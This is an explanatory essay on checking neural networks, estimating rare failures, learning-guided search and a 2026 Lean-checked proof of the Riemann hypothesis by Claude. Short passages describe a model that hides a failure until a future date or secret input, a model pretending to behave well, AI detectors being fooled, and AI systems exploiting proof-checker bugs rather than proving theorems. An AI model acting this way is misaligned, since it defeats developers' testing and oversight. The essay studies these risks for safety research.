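Some networks are easy to check by design. In a two-level lattice network, the output is the largest of several values, each of which is the smallest of a group of linear functions. To prove that the output never exceeds a limit, it is enough to show, for each group, that no input makes all its functions exceed the limit. This takes one linear program per group, each solvable in polynomial time. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but the result may be exponentially larger, so the method helps only if the developer finds a small network of this kind that performs the task.

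Interval bound propagation, a common fast method for checking a network, calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, layer by layer. Its bounds are sound, but they can be loose because it doesn't account for how values depend on each other. If x is between 0 and 1, it may give a range of −1 to 1 for x − x. Developers can also make a network easier to check through *certified training*, which rewards it for tight bounds as well as for good answers.

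Agarwal's experiment used interval bounds on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The bounds certified the desired property on up to 49% of the relevant region but failed at 64% and above. Agarwal interprets this as the gap that the paper's second theorem predicts. However, 32 ReLUs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A computer could check every piece exactly in well under a second, so the failure shows a weakness of interval bounds rather than a limit on verification. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may not hold on the whole region.

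### What current verifiers handle

An annual competition tests which problems these methods can solve in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. For each problem, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds more carefully than the interval method. When these bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a certain ReLU is on and one where it is off. With n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n cases, but good bounds often settle a problem after far fewer. Second place went to a tool that two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant.

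| Task | Weights | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 |
| Image classification with vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generation | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks in the problems, and the tools could not necessarily verify all of them. The number of weights is also a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators, for example, are large but have only five inputs to vary. GPT-3 has over 40 million times as many weights as the sentence classifier, which is the network here most like a language model.

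Most properties proved about image classifiers are also local, such as whether a network still recognises one particular picture after small changes. If each of the picture's 3,072 colour values can shift up or down by one step out of 256, a single proof covers about 10^1465 pictures, far too many to check one by one. But there are about 10^7398 possible pictures, so the proof covers almost none of them. Nobody has a formal definition of "picture of a cat" that would allow a proof about all such pictures.

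Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. They reject a claimed proof if another tool produces a valid counterexample. As in debate, a false claim may therefore go unnoticed if no opponent can refute it. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so in rare borderline cases a network could violate a property that a tool has proved.

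### Why ordinary software is easier

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had long gone unnoticed. Such proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, far larger than the number of possible 1,000-token prompts.

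A short proof can cover every input to a program because programs repeat simple steps. Suppose a loop copies a file into memory one byte at a time. We can prove that it never writes past the end of the available space by showing that the write position starts within the limit and that no single step can move it outside. This proof holds for a file of any permitted size and doesn't get longer as the file grows. Programmers choose such structures because they have to understand the code. Ordinary training rewards a network only for its outputs, so nothing ensures that its weights have a structure that allows a short proof.

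The proofs are still enormous, averaging about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 cases in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof. In interactive proof terms, Claude is an untrusted prover and the checker is the verifier. People only have to trust the checker and make sure the proved statement is the one they care about.

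A library that never crashes can still return wrong results. The proofs also assume simplified models of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor, so they don't cover faults in the real ones, and they don't apply to inputs above the size limit. Proofs about neural networks are much more restricted and may cover only tiny changes to a single picture.

An AI system that writes proofs could do some of the same work for neural networks, but it can't find a short proof where none exists, and it needs a formal statement to prove. "Gives harmless advice" is harder to formalise than "doesn't crash". The software around the network is a more promising target. Gumbau Mezquita discusses shielding, which restricts what a system can do instead of certifying the system. For example, a small program could pass on an AI agent's commands only if they are on an approved list. A proof that this program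 works correctly would cover every possible output of the network, because it wouldn't depend on how the network behaves. Someone would still have to choose the list well, since the proof wouldn't show that the approved commands are harmless in every combination.

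## Estimating failures too rare to sample

When nobody can prove that a network never fails, developers can still run it on many inputs and count the failures. This works for networks of any size and requires no knowledge of their weights. But rarer failures take more tests to rule out, and very rare ones take more than developers can feasibly run.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution that the model will face in use. The probability that the model passes every trial is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

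$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n \ln(1-p) \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. The 3/n bound uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small.

If a model passes a thousand random trials without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once in a billion inputs, they need three billion trials without a failure. At one second per trial, that takes 95 years on one machine or about five weeks on 1,000 machines. Someone also has to judge the outputs, which would take one person 5,700 years of nonstop work at a minute each. Such rare failures still matter, because a model with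 that failure rate that answers a billion requests a day would fail about once a day.

Smaller tests are almost useless for estimating such rare failures. A model that fails once in a billion inputs passes a million trials 99.9% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true failure rate is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no failures, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10^(−10) from one of 10^(−20).

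Some methods can estimate lower probabilities by splitting a rare event into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for the probability that a model gives a particular token its highest score. The method estimates how often the token's score reaches a first level, how often inputs that reach that level also reach the next, and so on, then multiplies the results. If each of nine stages has a probability of 1/10, a few thousand inputs per stage could be enough to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event. But the score has to rise gradually on the way to the failure, so the method doesn't work for a failure that only an exact password triggers.

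### When the inputs change

The 3/n bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of k and the bound becomes 3k/n, but usually nobody knows such a k.

Suppose a model passes three billion trials but fails on a kind of prompt that makes up one in ten billion test inputs. The test will probably include no such prompt. If somebody then publishes the prompt and one request in a thousand uses it, the model fails that often. The prompt is now ten million times as common as it was in testing, so k is ten million and the correct bound is 1% instead of one in a billion.

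In other cases there is no bound at all. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, describes a model that waits until the year 2032 to fail. If the test inputs all come from earlier years, the model can pass any number of trials. A model could also wait until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, and testers couldn't create that input even if they suspected the problem.

### The matching sampling principle

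The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants to estimate such probabilities from a model's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential advantage with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating this probability by sampling takes about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

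ARC's general claim is the *matching sampling principle*. For every type of network M, it says, there is an estimator G that predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does for the same amount of computation. G receives the weights θ and an explanation π of their structure, which is at most about as long as the weights themselves. If it may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor, its error must satisfy

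$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. One part of the input, c, sets the question, and the other part, x, varies at random within it. Without c, the explanation could just contain the answer. Because G has to be accurate on average over many questions, the explanation has to describe the network more generally.

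The estimate must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that G computes it from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical conjecture.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough to estimate rare failures. Suppose the failure rate is one in a billion and G may take as long as a million runs. The formula then allows a typical error of about 3 × 10^(−8), which is 30 times the failure rate. An estimator that always answered "zero" would meet this standard. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones, as in the example with three conditions, but the principle doesn't imply this.

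### Averaging the Liouville function

ARC uses an example from number theory to show how a mechanistic estimate differs from a sample average. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the integers from 1 to 2^30 (about a billion).

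Suppose we check 100 random numbers and find +1 for 60 of them and −1 for 40. The values add up to 20. The two estimates are

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{20}{100} = 0.2, \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{20}{2^{30}} \approx 0.00000002.$$

The sampling estimate treats the other billion numbers as similar to the 100. The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ is equally often +1 and −1 and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Under this assumption, the 100 results provide no information about the rest, so they affect the estimate only through their own tiny share of the total.

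If the assumption is right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by 0.1, so the mechanistic estimate is thousands of times more accurate. But if the function is always +1, sampling gives the right answer after 100 checks, whereas the mechanistic estimate stays near zero until someone supplies an explanation.

Mathematicians have proved that the long-run average of λ is zero. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, limits how fast the sum of λ's values can grow, which supports the estimate here. It does not establish that the values are independent, although ARC writes that it would.

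### Cumulant propagation

For neural networks, the main mechanistic method so far is *cumulant propagation*. It is needed because a good estimate has to keep track of how parts of a computation depend on each other. For example, a small logical circuit might output 1 if "a and b" and "b and c" are both true, where a, b and c are random bits. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives a 1/16 probability of outputting 1. The true probability is 1/8, because both parts depend on b.

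*Cumulants* are numbers that describe a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together. Cumulants of order three and above describe connections among larger groups of quantities. These higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

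*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a function such as ReLU. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

For a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4, the weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU of this sum averages 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Calculating this average doesn't require running the unit, while sampling would take about 85,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.01.

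In deeper layers, the units' values are correlated and no longer Gaussian. The algorithm therefore carries all cumulants up to some order K from one layer to the next. For weighted sums, the new cumulants follow exactly from the old ones. For the ReLU, the algorithm approximates the function with the first few terms of a polynomial series, calculates the cumulants of the result and drops the less important ones. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

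A larger K makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but requires more computation. A layer with 256 units has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants, although many are equal. Wu and colleagues save a lot of computation by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form.

### Results for random networks

If n is the number of units per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that the time for a squared error of order ε² is

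$$\text{sampling: } O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The theorem assumes random Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs, polynomial activations in place of the ReLU, and a fixed number of layers while the width grows. It also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². Most importantly for safety, the error is an average over random networks, so the method, unlike a compact proof, can be badly wrong about a particular network without warning.

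Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 confirm the advantage at modest depth. Counted in arithmetic operations, it is a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised them.

Cumulant propagation is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it estimated the probability that an output value exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, and it beat every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 100 times lower than that.

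ARC has also found mechanistic methods for several problems that don't involve neural networks, such as estimating what fraction of variable settings satisfy a random logical formula. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, most of these methods roughly match or beat sampling, but the one for permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s is further behind.

The method does much worse on deep networks. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, adding fourth-order cumulants already makes it worse than sampling. In 2026 ARC organised a contest for better algorithms, acknowledging that its own methods "break down as the depth grows". The first main phase used 32 layers of 256 units, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey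 by a participant, cites measurements in which the advantage of third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to a factor of 1.3 at 32 layers.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 1/8 in the first phase. For the next phase, the organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 units. This lowers the ratio to 1/64, the same as for the successful four-layer networks. The organisers wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive, but still expected depth to be a challenge.

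### Why trained networks need an explanation

In a random network, low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information, but training can change this. Suppose a unit learns to compute the parity of 20 random bits. Knowing any 19 of the bits doesn't help predict the result, so the relationship between the bits and the result appears only in a cumulant of order 21. A layer of 256 units has about 4 × 10^50 cumulants of that order. No computer can track them all, so the estimator needs the explanation π to identify which ones matter.

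ARC bases its belief that such explanations exist on the *no-coincidence principle*, which it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle is that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

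ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never map two inputs to the same output. A circuit that maps 30 bits to 30 bits has roughly one billion inputs, of which about a million end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,000 of these million inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 10^(−445). Some circuits do have no such outputs, for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns every input ending in ten zeros into an output ending in ten ones.

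The conjecture says that every circuit with the property has a reasonably short explanation that a fast verifier accepts, while the verifier accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every true statement of the form "no solution exists" has a short proof. ARC's version is weaker because it lets the verifier accept some false explanations. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, but are agnostic about whether it is true. If ARC's conjecture turned out false for a deep reason, ARC might change its research direction.

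### Watching the training

Even if every network has an explanation, finding it may be infeasible. For a model with a trillion weights, the explanation could be about a trillion numbers long, far too long to find by trying every possibility. The matching sampling principle would then be another guarantee that needs infeasible computation. Cryptography suggests that the structure in finished weights can be so well hidden that no feasible analysis would reveal more than running the network does.

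ARC therefore proposes to build the explanation during training. A second algorithm would record the structure that each change to the weights adds. In this "train and explain" version of the principle, the second algorithm may take at most a constant factor longer than training. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

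The explaining algorithm's output need not make sense to people, because only the estimator uses it. The estimator uses it without checking it, so the guarantee depends on the explaining algorithm having access to the real training process. ARC thinks that making the explanations checkable could multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, which would hardly be feasible for a large model.

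Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, even if no catastrophe had occurred in a test. Wu and colleagues tried a simple form of this by training a small network to imitate a random one, using cumulant estimates instead of samples. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### What remains unproved

No theorem yet covers networks in which every layer is trained. ARC has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights are trained, but in 2025 it described that problem as unsolved. An ARC researcher wrote in a later overview that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a useful explanation, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

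Real data raises a separate difficulty because nobody has a formula for the requests people send to a chatbot. We can't deduce from a model's weights, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. ARC would learn such facts from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, whereas nature has not been optimised to do so. But a kind of request missing from the samples could also be missing from the estimated distribution, so this approach doesn't remove the problem of changing inputs.

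It can also be hard to separate facts about the world from facts about the model. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi asks how to distinguish them. It is a fact about the data that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if "the model behaves nicely when asked" is also treated as a fact about the data, the explanation could miss a model that is only pretending. ARC replied in 2026 that it now aims to explain everything a model computes and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring the simplest ones. It hasn't yet tested this on real networks.

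The estimator also needs a formal definition of a catastrophe. ARC suggests using other AI systems to detect catastrophes, but a more capable model might fool them. ARC hopes to notice when an output looks good for an unusual reason, but according to the overview, nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that explanations exist for everything a network does. The director gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

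## How learning shortens search when answers can be checked

ARC hopes to avoid an infeasible search for explanations by assembling them while a network trains. Learning can also make other searches feasible, especially when a program can check each candidate, as with mathematical proofs. Levin's universal search relies on the same kind of check, but it starts each problem without experience from earlier ones, and finding a solver of l bits multiplies the running time by a factor of 2^l.

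### Experience as a shorter description

The length l depends on what the searcher already has. Solomonoff observed that reusing parts of earlier solvers shortens the description of a new one, and each bit saved halves the bound on search time.

Suppose a task needs a 1,000-byte solver that runs in a millisecond. Describing it from scratch takes 8,000 bits, which is too long for any search to reach. But if the solver consists of running three programs from a library of 1,000 earlier ones, ten bits are enough to name each program. The description is then 30 bits long, and trying all 2^30 descriptions of that length at a millisecond each takes about 12 days.

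A larger library can make the search longer. With a million programs, it takes 20 bits to name one and 60 bits to name three, so the bound rises to 36 million years. To benefit from a lot of experience, a search has to give the shortest codes to the programs most likely to help with the task.

Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, from the early 2000s, was an early attempt to shorten search by learning from previous tasks. It works through a series of tasks and stores each successful program so that later programs can call it or copy and edit it. On a new task, it spends half its time extending the latest successful program and the other half testing programs that start afresh. If the stored programs don't help, the search therefore takes at most twice as long as it would have without them.

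In Schmidhuber's main experiment, the system first had to write any given number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It found a general program for this in roughly a third of a day on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found one for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs, and solved it for up to 30 disks, which takes over a billion moves. Experience with the first task had changed the search and made the second program easier to find. However, Schmidhuber had chosen the easier first task to teach the system about recursion, which the Towers of Hanoi needs, and had designed the programming language by hand.

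### How much time experience can save

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) apply Solomonoff's idea to language models. If answers can be checked, a solver can eventually find a correct one without any data by trying every candidate. Data can only save time, and they prove how much.

They measure information by Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest one that does so when given y. For a solution h and training data D, the largest possible speed-up satisfies

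$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D) = K(h) - K(h \mid D),$$

where I(h:D) is the *algorithmic information* that the solution and the data share. Small correction terms are left out.

Suppose the manufacturer of the 100-digit lock starts every combination with the same 90 randomly chosen digits and picks new random digits only for the last ten. Someone who has seen a few of these combinations needs at most 10^10 attempts to open a new lock, instead of 10^100. The search is shorter by a factor of 10^90, or about 2^299, and the exponent matches the roughly 299 bits of information in the 90 shared digits.

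Achille and Soatto also prove a ceiling. If the data and the new task come from the same source q, then

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) \le K(q).$$

A full description of the manufacturer's method must include the 90 digits, so here the ceiling is slightly above 299 bits, and the data nearly reaches it. If the manufacturer drew all 100 digits at random each time, one sentence would describe the method, so the ceiling would be low and old combinations would be useless. The ceiling would also be low if the first 90 digits were those of π. A search that tries candidates with short descriptions first would then reach those digits early without having seen any locks.

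Achille and Soatto conclude that learning can save the most time when the source of the data is complex. This is compatible with the Occam bound, by which simpler rules take fewer examples to learn, because that bound is about accuracy, which the check already guarantees here. A complex source makes a large speed-up possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if the manufacturer picks different starting digits for each model of lock, combinations from one model don't help with another.

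To estimate how the speed-up grows with more data, they assume a version of Hilberg's law, an empirical pattern in human text. In its original form, two samples of n tokens each share information proportional to n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. For a solution that is T tokens long, training on n tokens then gives

$$\log(\text{speed-up}) = T^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

If T is 10,000, β is 1/2 and the logarithm is base 2, a million training tokens give a speed-up of 2^95 and a hundred million give 2^99.5. The speed-up cannot exceed 2^100, however much data is used.

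Nobody can calculate the speed-up for a real task, because no program can compute K. If one could, a program of a few thousand bits could go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a description of only a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Compressing a file gives an upper bound on its complexity, but I(h:D) is the difference between two complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low.

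K also ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. A short program can print a proof of any provable theorem by trying all texts in order, so by this measure the proof contains little information, even if finding it takes a very long time. The equation is therefore more useful for lock combinations, where the searcher lacks information, than for proofs, where the searcher lacks time.

Achille and Soatto end by warning that if running time isn't penalized, a solver can get perfect results by brute force without learning anything. They call such models "savants". A model that tries all of the roughly one million candidates for a 20-bit answer will always succeed, but this doesn't prepare it for a 100-bit answer. They suggest measuring success per unit of time or computation instead of accuracy alone. The warning matters most for tasks with short answers, since no computer can find a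 long proof by brute force.

### Levin tree search

A common way to use a language model on a checkable task is to generate complete attempts until one passes. Achille and Soatto point out that the average time this takes can be infinite even if most attempts are short, because a few may never end. They recommend keeping several attempts open and dividing the time among them, as Levin's search does with programs.

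*Levin tree search* does this for tasks that consist of a series of moves. A *policy*, usually a learned one, gives each possible move in a position a probability. The probability π of a sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and d is their number. The search always continues from the position with the lowest d/π, so it prefers short and plausible sequences but turns to less plausible ones when those fail. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, state the main guarantee. If some solution has length d and probability π, then

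$$\text{expansions} \le 1 + \frac{d}{\pi},$$

where an expansion means looking at a position and listing its possible moves.

To prove the bound, let c be the value of d/π for the solution. Until the search reaches the solution, every sequence it has explored has a value of at most c, so its length is at most c times its probability. No two of the sequences that the search hasn't extended further can both happen, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and their lengths add up to at most c. Every explored position except the starting one lies on one of these sequences, so there are at most c such positions.

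For a solution with 50 moves and four options at each step, a uniform policy gives every sequence a probability of 4^(−50), and the bound is about 6 × 10^31 expansions. At a million expansions a second, that is two billion billion years. If the policy instead gives each right move a probability of 0.9, the bound is

$$\frac{50}{0.9^{50}} \approx 9{,}700,$$

which takes a hundredth of a second. The policy acts as a code for solutions. It shortens the description of this one from 100 bits to 7.6, and as in Solomonoff's argument each bit saved halves the bound.

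| Probability of each right move | Bound for 50 moves | Bound for 500 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (uniform) | 6.3 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^303 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 × 10^16 | 1.6 × 10^153 |
| 0.9 | 9,700 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 76,000 |

The bound still grows exponentially with the length of the solution, so a policy that is good enough for 50 moves can be useless for 500. The bound also rises sharply if the policy gives even one correct move a low probability. If one of the 50 right moves has a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 0.9, the bound rises from 9,700 to 8.7 million. If that move has a probability of zero, the search never finds the solution. Orseau and colleagues therefore mix in a small uniform probability for every move.

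Training adjusts the policy to minimize the sum of d/π over the known solutions, which directly lowers the bound on the total search time. At first the search solves only the problems that need few expansions. The policy learns from those solutions, and the search retries the rest with the improved policy. This continues until the search has solved all 50,000 training problems, which took less than two hours per puzzle on one 64-core server.

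The policy combines many simple predictors, each of which sees only a small part of the position. With this design, training can find the best settings for a given set of solutions, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks. An earlier version of the method used a neural network and trained on the same problems. Both versions then faced new problems:

| Puzzle | Solved, simple predictors | Average expansions | Solved, neural network | Average expansions |
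|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 100% | 2,132 | 100% | 2,640 |
| The Witness | 100% | 103 | 100% | 520 |
| Sliding puzzle with 24 tiles | 100% | 5,667 | 0.9% | 39,006 |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and the general problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE. The results don't contradict this, because the test levels were of the same kind as the training levels and not the hardest possible. The search also solved every level in a separate, harder set, but it needed about 48,000 expansions on average.

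The sliding puzzle has about 8 × 10^24 reachable positions, so solving it after a few thousand expansions is impressive. But the neural network failed on more than 99% of the same puzzles, even though the same theorem applied to it. The theorem guarantees a fast search if the policy is good, but not that training will produce a good policy.

Orseau and colleagues also trained a policy for Rubik's cube, starting with cubes at most five turns from the solution and gradually scrambling them more. On fully scrambled cubes, the search needed an average of 498 expansions and 16 milliseconds. DeepCubeA, an earlier system, needed about 600,000 expansions, but it was designed to find short solutions. Its solutions averaged 21.5 turns, compared with 82 for the new method. Orseau and colleagues call this comparison cursory.

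In 2024 the same three researchers published a variant, *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, that can start a new search from any position it has reached. A *rerooter*, which can also be learned, gives more weight to positions that seem closer to a solution. Suppose it recognises four landmarks that divide the 50-move solution into five stretches of ten moves. Even with a uniform policy, each stretch takes at most about ten million expansions, so all five take about 52 million instead of 6 × 10^31. The proved bound also includes a factor for the rerooter's uncertainty about which positions are landmarks. This works like the lock that clicks when a digit is right, except that the search has to learn which positions indicate progress.

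### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that its other zeros all have real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies essentially the best possible estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude.

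The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines.

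Brute force could not have found even the short version, which has 76,000 lines. If each line contained only ten bits of information, there would be 2^760,000 candidates, a number with almost 229,000 digits. If the checker could test only complete proofs, even a system that got each line right 99% of the time would get all 76,000 right about once in 10^332 attempts.

Such a search is feasible because Lean can check each lemma (an intermediate result) separately. If one attempt at a lemma fails, the system can try again without losing the rest. But Lean can't determine whether a correct lemma will help prove the theorem. A system could prove true statements forever without getting any closer, so somebody or something has to choose which lemmas to prove.

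*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes starting from two quite different ideas, one of them new, that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge decided to combine them and picked the right counterpart of that setting in the full problem. From there Claude increasingly took the lead and "far outpaced" Alpöge towards the end.

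Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion for how long to make a chain of transformations in the new proof. Sergei Stepanov's 20th-century argument for an analogous problem about polynomials relies on the fact that a polynomial can have the same root several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof uses the long chain to imitate repeated roots.

The work also relied on earlier mathematics, some of it very recent. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November with the proof of the generalised hypothesis. In Achille and Soatto's terms, the proof probably shared a lot of information with what Claude had already learned, but nobody can measure how much.

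It is also unclear how much Alpöge's guidance contributed. In Levin tree search, a hint that gives away a move with a policy probability of one in a thousand makes the bound a thousand times smaller, so a few expert hints can decide whether a search is feasible. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. The evidence is mainly Alpöge's own account, and no one has repeated the search without such guidance.

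### Checking 17 million lines

Experts could not make sense of the argument as Alpöge's note outlined it. One told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

AI-written Lean code should pass four tests before anyone trusts it, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained a week earlier. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities published the day after the release, reports that the proof passes all four: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

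Experts had already vetted the formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche accepted the 62-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 processor threads. Another checker, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. Lean's own checker had accepted each of the 175,187 files separately but was still checking the export that evening because it uses only one thread. In Rubinstein's test, even the short version took five hours to pass all six checkers, which is still negligible compared with the search for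 the proof.

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker declined the long proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. This made them incomplete but not unsound, so their declining it is no evidence against the proof.

A checker that accepts a false proof would be much worse. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, including in Lean's. Some people worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has seen this only when someone explicitly asked for it, but the possibility was reason enough to build con-leche, a checker that itself comes with a proof.

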